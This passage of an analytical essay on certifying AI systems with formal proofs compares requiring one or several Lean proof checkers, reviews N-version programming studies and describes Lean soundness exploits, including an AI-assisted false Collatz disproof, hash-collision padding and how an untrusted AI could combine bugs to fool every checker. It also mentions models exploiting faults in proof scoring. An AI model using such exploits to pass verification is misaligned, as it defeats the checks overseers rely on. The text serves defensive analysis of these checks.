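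The arena's results give a more realistic picture of false rejections. The official kernel accepted all 150 valid proofs. Nanoda declined two, and lean4lean wrongly rejected seven others, including two large proof developments. A rule requiring all three checkers to accept a proof would have rejected nine, or 6%, while a two-of-three rule would have accepted every one. The rate for ordinary certificates is probably lower, because many of the tests are deliberately awkward.

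Two false proofs in Lean are evidence against accepting a proof whenever a majority of checkers accept it. The kernel bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was also in lean4lean, because Carneiro had ported that part from the official kernel, but Nanoda did not have it. Two of the three checkers would therefore have accepted a proof that exploited only this bug. The August release notes describe another false proof, which both the official kernel and Nanoda accepted. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug behind that proof. Requiring up-to-date versions of all three checkers to accept a proof should have blocked both.

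The rules also differ in how much harm a bad checker can do. If every checker must accept a proof, adding another can't let more false proofs through, provided it runs separately and can't interfere with the others. At worst, the new checker rejects valid proofs. Under a majority rule, poor checkers can outvote a good one. If one checker accepts 0.1% of false proofs and two others accept 5% each, the majority accepts about 0.26%, which is more than the good checker would accept alone.

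For safety certificates, then, requiring unanimity looks like the better rule, but it needs a procedure for disputes. When checkers disagree about a proof, at least one is wrong or does not support something the proof uses. The authority could hold the certificate while experts find the cause, and the operator could meanwhile rewrite the proof to avoid the disputed feature. This delays some safe systems, but it also gives the authority a steady supply of bug reports.

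Running several checkers takes a modest amount of computing time. On the arena's standard measure, checking Mathlib takes the official kernel about 34 minutes, lean4lean 40 and Nanoda 16. Running all three takes about 90 minutes of processor time, or 40 minutes if they run at the same time on separate computers. Keeping each checker correct and up to date is the greater burden, because it requires people's work. De Moura stresses the need for current versions in the postmortem, because the false Collatz disproof also got past a week-old copy of Nanoda through an unrelated bug that Bailey had since fixed.

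That episode shows a weakness in the table's arithmetic. Multiplying probabilities makes sense for accidental errors, but an attacker can look for a bug in each checker separately and then try to build one proof that exploits them all. If the bugs combine easily, the attacker's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of checkers, so three checkers would take about three times as much work to defeat as one, far short of the table's ten-thousandfold improvement. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that an attacker could combine the July bug with unrelated bugs in an external checker. Not every bug can be combined this way, and the attacker has to find all the bugs before any of them is fixed.

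### Several specifications or world models

The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows a system to have more than one specification or world model, so an authority could require several independent ones, as with checkers. For the grid controller, one team might build a world model from the physics of generators and power lines, and another from years of measurements. The authority would require a proof that the controller stays within its limits in both models. The guarantee would then hold as long as at least one model covers what the real grid does.

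Separate teams could also write separate specifications. If one team limits only the grid's frequency and another also limits the temperature of transformers, a controller that must meet both specifications can't overheat a transformer unnoticed. A majority rule would be a poor choice here. If only one team out of three thinks of overheating, the authority would certify a controller that damages transformers by overheating them, as long as it meets the other two specifications.

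Two checkers for the same logic should agree, so a disagreement points to a fault or a missing feature, but two world models can differ because nobody knows how fast a certain generator responds or how customers will behave in a heatwave. Requiring the controller to be safe in both models then makes it more cautious, and it may keep more generators in reserve. If the models differ too much, there may be no controller that is safe in both, and the authority must decide which model to revise.

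Adding a model takes far more work than adding a checker. A new checker for Lean can serve every system whose proofs use Lean. A second model of a transmission network needs its own data and audit, and each controller needs another proof based on that model. An authority would probably require a second model only for the assumptions that matter most, such as how the network responds to losing a major line.

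### The argument about software monocultures

Security experts made a similar argument about operating systems two decades ago. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. If nearly every computer runs the same system, an attack that works on one works on nearly all. They warned that critical infrastructure could be "disrupted in a single blow" and concluded that "the goal must be to break the monoculture" (quoted in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003).

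The comparison is with farming, where a disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field holds the same crop. Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, added that monocultures in nature need ever more energy and fertiliser to sustain them. According to EDRi, a European digital-rights group, the 2003 report called for government intervention and for Microsoft to publish certain specifications. Published specifications help others build compatible alternatives, just as the public description of Lean's export format helps people build checkers.

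The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 showed how much damage one shared fault can do. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty configuration file to computers running its Falcon software. The company used a program to check such files before release, but a bug in that program let the file through, and Windows machines that loaded it crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

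A second, separately written validation program might have blocked the faulty file. If each airline had used a mixture of security products, some of its computers would have kept running. A slower release would also have limited the damage, and CrowdStrike later promised to send updates to small groups of machines first. An authority could release new versions of a shared checker in the same way, which would cost much less than maintaining a second checker.

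Geer and de Moura propose different uses of diversity. Geer wanted different computers to run different software. Giving the 200 grid controllers different checkers in the same way would leave the expected number of void certificates at 2. De Moura wants every proof to pass every checker. If two checkers each have an independent 1% chance of a flaw that voids certificates, and a certificate remains valid as long as one of them is sound, the chance of losing all 200 certificates falls from 1% to 0.01%. The expected number of void certificates then falls from 2 to 0.02.

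If someone finds a bug in one checker, the authority can suspend it while its developers repair it, and temporarily keep certificates valid because the other checker accepted them. Operators would not have to switch off 200 controllers on the day the bug is announced.

Critics replied to Geer that the benefits of diversity were overstated. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg pointed out that 16 of 29 security advisories from one year concerned Linux or other open-source products. He argued that attackers target whatever is popular, so the alternatives would be attacked too as they gained users. This is a fair objection to the idea that switching products makes a computer safe. It is a weaker objection to requiring several checkers for one proof, since that requirement is based on the assumption that each checker has bugs.

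Ken Birman and Fred Schneider gave a more careful reply in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). They considered how attackers would respond to diversity and concluded that its value depends on the type of attack. A monoculture can help against attacks that exploit bad settings, because experts can work out one good configuration for everybody. Diversity is an obstacle to attacks that exploit programming errors. Attacks that abuse trust, for example by using a stolen password, work whatever software the victim runs. They favoured a monoculture combined with automated diversity, such as randomly rearranging a program's memory on each computer, which makes an attack harder to repeat without requiring anyone to write a second program.

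The same distinctions apply to certification. A soundness bug is a programming error, so a second, independent checker can catch a proof that exploits it. Extra checkers help less with wrong settings, because each one has options that someone must set correctly, such as which axioms to allow. Adding checkers doesn't help if the specification omits a danger.

### The case against several checkers

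Few people understand Lean's logic well enough to write or audit a kernel, and every additional checker takes some of their time. If they all worked on one checker, it would presumably have fewer bugs. But in the earlier example, two independent checkers would still be better than one with a 1% error rate unless dividing the experts between them raised each checker's error rate to at least 10%, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

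New checkers also bring new bugs. Nine arena entries, for example, accept invalid proofs. If the authority demands unanimity, such a bug does not let a false proof through by itself. But checkers read files from untrusted sources, and a file that corrupts a checker's memory might let an attacker interfere with the rest of the machine. The August release fixed a memory fault in the official kernel that an attacker could have extended into a proof of False. An authority should therefore run each checker in isolation and collect the answers separately.

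The most serious objection is that the checkers share too much. The Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation", because Carneiro derived it directly from the official kernel. Nanoda has its own code but aims to implement the same language, and Breitner says there is little to use as a specification of that language besides the official kernel. When Nanoda accepted a harmless kind of declaration that the official kernel rejected, he counted it as an error for the sake of compatibility. Developers who settle doubtful cases by copying the official kernel may also copy its mistakes.

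A contradiction in the logic itself would be worse still, since every correct checker would accept a proof of False. Carneiro proved an earlier version of Lean's logic consistent, assuming a strong but widely studied form of set theory, but Lean 4 changed the logic enough that this proof no longer applies directly. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* explains that many safety properties, such as "the program never enters a forbidden state", state that something holds in infinitely many cases, each of which a computer could test. A valid proof of such a statement guarantees its truth if the logic is consistent, but guarantees nothing if the logic is inconsistent, however many programs have checked it.

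Shared faults limit what extra checkers can achieve. Suppose a tenth of a checker's 1% error rate comes from the language definition, the export tool or something else all the checkers share. The chance that every checker accepts a false proof then cannot fall below 0.1%, however many checkers the authority uses. To get below that, the authority would need proofs in a second logic, such as Rocq's. Someone would also have to translate the specification and the world model, and a translation error could leave the two proofs about different systems.

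## Whether independently built checkers fail independently

Multiplying the error rates of separate checkers gives the chance that they all make a mistake together only if a mistake in one makes a mistake in another no more likely. Software engineers argued over this assumption in the 1980s, when railways and aircraft makers began to use N-version programming. In this method, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same input, and the system compares their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives the example of Swedish State Railways, which ran two programs for signal control around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. A rule that every checker must accept a safety certificate works the same way, because any disagreement blocks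 approval.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, to write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

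The students' programs were individually reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Six never failed, the average program failed on 0.07% of the inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. At those rates, two or more independent programs would have failed on the same input in about 127 of the million tests. The actual count was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

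The two groups of students were 3,000 miles apart, yet some of their programs failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on only 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

Some of these failures came from programmers making the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer after rounding. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by calculating an angle, but checked for only one of the two possible values, zero and 180 degrees. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common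 ones. They did not think an unclear specification was to blame, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. They called the student programmers' working methods casual, 200 acceptance tests too few, and a six-page specification too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

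Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. Some of their own programs had failed together because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ.

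Their best evidence was a replication by a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, written using a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. That seems to settle the narrow question, at least for small programs written by students. Nobody had shown whether professional teams share fewer mistakes, and *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still described the correlation of faults as debatable in 2005.

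Extra versions still help, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. Voting among three of their programs cut the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, a factor of about 18. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been roughly 600. In the NASA experiment, three versions cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%, a factor of about 30. Most engineers would welcome either improvement, but promising a regulator a 600-fold improvement would have overstated the benefit.

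A certification authority can measure how often its own checkers fail together if the rate is one in a thousand, but confirming a rate of one in a billion would take billions of tests. For this reason, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical systems need.

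### Why hard inputs make programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by people who never communicate can still fail together. Among all the programmers who might have written a checker, let θ(*x*) be the share whose checker would fail by accepting the invalid proof *x*.

Now pick two of these programmers at random. For a fixed *x*, their checkers fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs gives the overall rate:

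P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second equality is the definition of variance. Under independence, the result would be only (E[θ])², the square of the average failure rate. Since a variance is never negative, two randomly chosen versions can't do better than independence on average, and they match it only if θ is the same for practically every input. Otherwise, one checker's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other failed too.

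Suppose 1% of invalid proofs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and no checker accepts the rest. The average failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

| Number of checkers | All accept, if independent | All accept, Eckhardt–Lee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

Two checkers both fail at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundred times the rate expected if they failed independently. Each additional checker makes a shared failure ten times rarer, when it would be a thousand times rarer under independence. If all the checkers share a flaw, such as an inconsistent logic, the inputs that trigger it have θ = 1, and adding checkers doesn't help.

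The formula also applies to the missile programs. On average, a pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, whereas squaring the average failure rate gives 0.5 in a million. When one program failed on an input, another had about a 1.8% chance of failing on it too, compared with 0.07% across all inputs.

Lean's checkers show similar clustering. In the Lean Kernel Arena in late November 2026, nine entries accepted invalid proofs, making 29 such mistakes in total. Sixteen of these were on five tests, all about nested types. A nested type is one whose definition puts the type inside a container. For example, a tree is a nested type if every node holds a list of smaller trees.

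Six entries accepted the same invalid proof in one of these tests. Some of the six are variants of one another, but they include four with different names and different programming languages or designs: nanoclo, lazylean, vow-lean-kernel and metalean. If these four failed independently, at the rates at which they accept invalid proofs, the expected number of tests in which all four fail would be about 1/15,000. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because developers write such tests to target known weaknesses and I chose the most striking one. But it suggests that nested types are hard for everybody.

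### Different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both programmers come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If method A has failure probabilities θ_A(*x*) and method B has θ_B(*x*), then:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

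A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose each method finds 1% of invalid proofs hard, again with θ = 0.1. If both find the same proofs hard, they fail together on one invalid proof in 10,000. If half of the hard proofs are the same, the rate is one in 20,000, and if none are, it is zero. The two checkers do better than independent ones only if fewer than one in a hundred of A's hard proofs are also hard for B, which would be hard to achieve with two programs that implement the same logic.

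Even partial differences between methods help. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, E[θ_A θ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of two A-checkers and two B-checkers. Littlewood and Miller also worked out the best way to allocate methods for some systems that work as long as one version works. Requiring every checker to accept a proof creates such a system, because one correct rejection stops a false proof. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule that avoided assumptions nobody can check in practice.

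An authority would have to look closely at what makes two checkers different. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cost was long the main obstacle to writing several versions, and that language models have made them much cheaper. The arena had five separate checkers in February 2026, according to Breitner. By November it had 36 entries, including ones in COBOL, Fortran, TeX and assembly language.

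These 36 checkers don't provide 36 independent checks. Several have names, such as nanobruijn and sokonanoda, that suggest they were derived from Nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes that program as "Not a nanoda fork". Translating a checker into another programming language removes some risks, such as a shared compiler bug, but keeps any mistake in the original's logic. Checkers written by one language model from the same material might also share its mistakes.

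The newer lean-inductive-models is arguably more different. It translates complicated type definitions into simpler ones and checks those. A developer who misunderstands the official rules for nested types would probably make a different mistake when writing such a translation than when implementing the rules directly.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof that both Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of Nanoda accepted.

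De Moura explains in the postmortem how it got past both. To handle a nested type, the official kernel replaces the container with a simpler auxiliary type. If the container took a parameter that its contents never mentioned, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type before the kernel checked it, so the parameter could contain nonsense. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught this, but a metaprogram can send a definition straight to the kernel.

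Nanoda did check the parameter, but its old version had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections, which are expressions that extract one field from a structured value. It didn't verify which type of structure the projection was for. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which preserves the trick, describes a projection for one structure applied to a value of a different one. Kumar's proof put such an expression in the parameter that the official kernel didn't check, and Nanoda checked the expression but accepted it.

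Lean4lean's code for these types is ported from the official kernel, and it had the same bug. Carneiro is working on a proof that lean4lean follows Lean's rules, but the proof did not yet cover this code. De Moura expects that completing the proof would have exposed the bug.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it as bug 14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and merged it after Joachim Breitner reviewed it. They later made the kernel stricter about such parameters in general, so it no longer relies only on checking their types.

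About a week before Gopinathan's report, Jeremy Chen reported the Nanoda bug and Chris Bailey fixed it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the Nanoda report. Breitner suggested that both discoveries happened around then because models had become strong enough to find such bugs. If the model did use the report, publishing a fix for one checker helps attackers target everyone who has not installed it. An authority could reduce this risk by updating all its checkers before accepting more certificates.

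The official kernel and Nanoda failed together because someone, or some model, had built an input that triggered both bugs. The bugs were unrelated, so this was not a common-mode failure of the kind that Knight and Leveson found.

### The hash-collision bug

More flaws came to light in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three ways to prove False that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported after searching with the company's internal models. One relied on a hash collision, and fewer checkers accepted it than the Collatz trick might suggest.

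Lean's kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal. The check can miss some equalities, so it may find that *A* equals *B* and *B* equals *C* but not that *A* equals *C*. To save time, the kernel also grouped expressions it had already found equal, which would put *A* and *C* together. It used these groups only when two expressions had the same hash, a short number calculated from each expression. Its answer could therefore depend on its earlier comparisons and on whether two hashes happened to match.

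Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows how to turn this into a false proof. The attacker pads the expressions so that their hashes match at one stage of the kernel's work and differ at a later one. The kernel then builds inconsistent rules for a type, in which one part treats a function as taking four arguments and another gives it only three. The attacker derives a contradiction from that mismatch.

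The Lean Kernel Arena's results for this test list 18 entries. Four accepted the false proof: an old version of the official kernel, two less established checkers (rpylean and nyaya), and parse-only, which accepted all the false proofs discussed here. Twelve entries, including nanoda and lean4lean, rejected it, one declined it and one crashed. By late November, none of the arena's 36 entries accepted it.

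Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* contains a second exploit of the same flaw. The old official kernel and parse-only accepted it, but rpylean and nyaya did not. Other checkers can therefore accept one exploit of a bug in the official kernel but not another exploit of the same bug.

Selsam also reported a flaw in how Lean's kernel distinguished propositions from data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract different data from them. When the kernel could not determine whether something was a proposition, it treated it as a non-proposition and allowed the extraction. Nanoda did the same. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* uses this flaw to prove False without a hash collision, and a variant of Nanoda still accepted the test after the main version began rejecting it.

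| Flaw in the official kernel | Nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (bug 14576) | Old version fooled through an unrelated bug | Had the same flaw |
| Hash collision | Rejected the false proof | Rejected the false proof |
| Unclear whether something is a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Probably unaffected |

Three bugs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but their causes help explain which ones other checkers shared. The hash collision came from a time-saving shortcut, and a developer writing a new kernel has no particular reason to choose the same shortcut. But every developer has to decide what to do when a type's status is unclear, and two made the same wrong decision. Lean4lean's shared bug came from copying code.

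The last of the three reports involved a counter in Lean's runtime, the support code that manages memory while a program runs. Checkers that do not use this runtime, such as Nanoda, were unaffected, but lean4lean is written in Lean and depends on the same runtime as the official kernel. Nanoda therefore looks like the more valuable second checker for an authority that already uses the official kernel, although lean4lean would have been better for the bug about propositions.

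### When an AI chooses the input

Everything in Eckhardt and Lee's model depends on the assumption that each input is a random draw from the same distribution. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that testing in one environment can't predict its reliability in another.

A capable AI searching for a proof could find rare inputs that ordinary use would seldom reach. The Virginia and California programs failed together on 323 inputs in a million, so a random input had a 0.03% chance of defeating both. Someone who knew one of those inputs could defeat both programs every time, even if it were the only one.

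Testing checkers on random inputs measures how often an invalid proof passes all of them, but an AI with a strong enough search needs only one such proof that it can find. The hash-collision exploit needed padding chosen to match the internal names that the official kernel gives its variables. Ordinary use would almost never produce such an input, so the kernel would have scored very well on a test with random proofs.

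Search can also find ways around a partial repair. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* preserves a variant of the proposition exploit that OpenAI's models generated. The variant never extracts a field directly, so a checker that blocked only that step would still be vulnerable. Lean's fix stops both versions because it rejects the unclear type itself.

Using several checkers still makes an exploit harder to find. An attacker can't combine separate exploits for each checker in one file, because every checker reads the whole file and would reject the parts that exploit another checker's bug. The bugs have to work together, as they did in the Collatz case, where one checker skipped the expression that the other misjudged.

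As an invented example, suppose each checker has ten undiscovered bugs, and a bug in one checker has a 2% chance of fitting with a given bug in another. Two checkers have 100 possible pairs of bugs, so the chance that at least one pair fits is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Three checkers have 1,000 possible triples. If each triple has a 0.02², or 0.04%, chance of fitting, the chance that at least one fits falls to about 33%.

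Reducing the number of bugs helps more. If each checker has only three bugs, the chance is about 17% with two checkers and 1% with three checkers. These figures are for the worst case, in which the AI finds every combination that works. They also depend on the combinations being independent, which is doubtful if the bugs cluster around nested types.

Defenders can use the same search. OpenAI's models found these flaws for Lean's developers, who repaired them and added defensive checks. Whether such searches make certificates safer depends on who searches first and how thoroughly. An authority could have strong AI systems search every new version of its checkers at length, and accept certificates from that version only if they find no flaws.

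### A bet on whether experts would notice

In 2026, after the Collatz case, two specialists publicly bet $256 on how well Lean and its users would withstand such a search. One works in cybersecurity and formal methods, and the other writes and reviews metaprograms for Lean's mathematical library. The security specialist wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Lean's comparator tool, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and its flaw still takes at least 48 hours to discover. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement being proved.

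Both expect AI systems to find more soundness bugs and to use them to cheat. The security specialist argues that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on proof-writing, where a program can score every attempt. Such training often produces models that exploit faults in the scoring, and he suspects that some of the bugs OpenAI reported may have been found this way. He also thinks people are bad at spotting deliberately obscure code and computers always have weaknesses nobody has considered. He concedes that anyone who reviewed the false Collatz disproof, including an AI model, could see that it was a cheat.

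The Lean programmer relies on having many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. If someone writes the malformed Collatz definition as ordinary Lean source code, for instance, Lean reports an error before the kernel checks it. Lean's interactive display also breaks when a user tries to examine the definition. An exploit would have to look normal under every test, and the commands for tampering with Lean are distinctive enough that a text search can often find them. Experts can also examine the proof safely by exporting it to a file that cannot run code.

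He is less confident about very long proofs. A small exploit is easy to find in a short proof, but an AI could hide one in millions of lines. He also says he has thought less about mistakes in the statement being proved. His opponent could win the bet through such a mistake even if no checker had a bug.

The bet was apparently still open in early December 2026. Its one-year term ends in the second half of 2027, and nobody appears to have reported a proof that meets its conditions.

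I find the Lean programmer's argument less reassuring for safety certificates than for mathematics. Experts start examining a claimed solution to a famous problem within hours, already suspecting that something is wrong. No experts would come to examine the certificate for the 143rd grid controller. If it passed every checker, the controller would go into service, and the 48 hours of expert scrutiny would probably start only after an accident.

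## The case that specifications and world models are the weaker point

No checker can catch a subtle mistake in the statement being proved, and such a mistake could decide the Lean bet. For example, three checkers could correctly approve a grid controller whose specification omits the temperature of the transformers.

Some critics of guaranteed safe AI think most of the danger lies in the specification and world model. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says of the three-part scheme that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification of what a system does, the implementation, and reality. Mistakes can enter between any level and the next. A proof can connect the implementation to the specification, but people still have to judge whether the specification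 captures what they want and whether the real world behaves as the world model predicts.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool used by about a million developers, wants formal verification to be one part of a portfolio. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the effort of auditing a world model could go directly into threat modelling, which is listing what could go wrong and working out why each item would or wouldn't be a problem. The two overlap, since modelling a power grid requires listing the ways it can fail, but a team can list threats without expressing all of them in a formal language.

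Another critic points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, because that also depended on the parachute, the weather and the computer's transistors. By one estimate, perfect software would remove about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

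Aviation offers more evidence for this view. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify that its systems met their safety requirements. It traces all modern aircraft failures to the requirements themselves. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not deal with the failure of a single sensor. The paper divides safety engineering into eight steps and finds only three of them in guaranteed safe AI: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the system. The missing steps include hazard analysis, which looks for ways a system could do harm, and checking that the requirements cover every hazard found. Bloomfield and Rushby count these among the most difficult and failure-prone steps.

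The aviation record is less reassuring about proof checkers than it looks, because engineers verify flight software mainly by reviewing and testing code. They also do not face an untrusted AI system that submits millions of attempted proofs.

### A calculation with three components

Suppose, for illustration, that the checker has a 0.1% chance of a flaw that voids a given certificate, the specification has a 2% chance and the world model has a 5% chance. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are sound is 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93.0%, which leaves a 7.0% chance of at least one flaw.

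| Improvement | Chance of at least one flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Perfect checker | 6.9% |
| Perfect specification | 5.1% |
| World model half as likely to be flawed | 4.5% |
| Perfect world model | 2.1% |

Making the checker perfect lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, while halving the chance of a flaw in the world model lowers it by about 2.4 points.

Now suppose 200 grid controllers share all three components. The expected number of void certificates is 14, and there is a 7.0% chance of losing all 200 together. If the controllers share only the checker, and each operator has a separate specification and world model with the same flaw rates, the expected number is still 14, but the chance of losing all 200 falls to about 0.1%. On these figures, nearly all the common-mode risk comes from sharing specifications and world models.

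The conclusion depends on the assumed 0.1% chance that the checker has a flaw that voids the certificate. If that chance were 10%, the total risk would be 16.2%, and a perfect checker would cut it by more than half. Given the bugs that people and AI systems found in Rocq and Lean in 2026, 10% is not absurd for a single kernel that has to withstand a determined search for flaws. The critics' view is therefore strongest when an authority already requires several up-to-date checkers.

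A soundness bug can also do more damage than an omission. With a proof of False, an AI system can "prove" that any controller is safe, whereas a specification that omits transformers still limits the frequency. However, an AI system can exploit an omission without cheating. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. If the cheapest way to hold the frequency steady is to run the transformers too hot, a controller designed to minimise costs will do so, and its proof will still be valid.

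### Verified distributed systems

If the critics are right, bugs in verified software should turn up mostly where the proof depends on things outside it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested this on three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol, a set of rules for staying consistent when machines crash or messages arrive late. The developers had proved that their code followed the protocol.

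Fonseca and colleagues read the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and disk errors, and found 16 bugs. They searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the implementation of a protocol, although protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to implement. They also counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each.

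Eleven of the 16 bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. The proofs depended on assumptions about this layer, much as a grid controller's proof depends on a world model. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that each message is delivered exactly once, but its shim layer sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. When an old message arrived twice, a server applied it twice and overwrote newer data, so a user could see the reply to a request but not the request.

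Verdi had a worse bug. Every thousand operations, it saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps destroyed the data.

Two more bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't require the servers to carry out each request only once. The program did so anyway, but it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove that protection. A bank using the changed program could make the same payment twice even though the proof was valid. IronFleet's developers had known about the omission but didn't consider it a bug, because they understood the consistency guarantee differently. People can therefore agree on the wording of a specification and still disagree about what it guarantees.

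The last three bugs were in the verification tools, and one of them could invalidate every proof. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output at the message that gave the number of errors. If the underlying solver crashed, that message reported no errors, and a later message mentioned the crash. The build program would then approve any program, even one that asserted False. The distributed version of IronFleet triggered this bug because it combined a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries.

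The study supports the critics, but Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in the core of the verifiers, so finding none there is little evidence that the core is free of them. IronFleet's proofs rely on Z3, one of the two solvers in which fuzzing later exposed hundreds of soundness bugs.

Little of this was common-mode failure, because each team had written its own shim layer. One exception was a function in the standard library of the OCaml programming language. If a message was too large to send, the function kept part of it and could attach that part to the next message. Chapar's servers could then store data that no user had sent, and any other program that used the function in the same way was at risk. Fonseca and colleagues recommend building shim layers that many projects can reuse. Reuse would raise the layers' quality but expose more systems to each remaining bug.

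### The attack on a proved Wi-Fi handshake

A wrong assumption spread much further in WPA2, the protocol that secured nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a laptop joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages, known as the handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers proved in 2005 that this key stays secret, and nobody found an attack on the handshake for more than a decade (Vanhoef 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*). Then Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found one, known as KRACK.

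The attacker sits between the laptop and the router and lets the first three messages through. When the laptop receives the third, it installs the key, sets a packet counter to zero and sends a confirmation. The attacker blocks the confirmation. The router treats its third message as lost and sends it again, as the standard specifies. The laptop then installs the same key again and resets the counter to zero.

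The reset matters because the laptop encrypts each packet with a string of bits, the keystream, calculated from the key and the counter. If *m* is the message and *s* is the keystream, the encrypted packet is *c* = *m* ⊕ *s*, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. After the reset, the laptop uses the same keystream for a second message, so:

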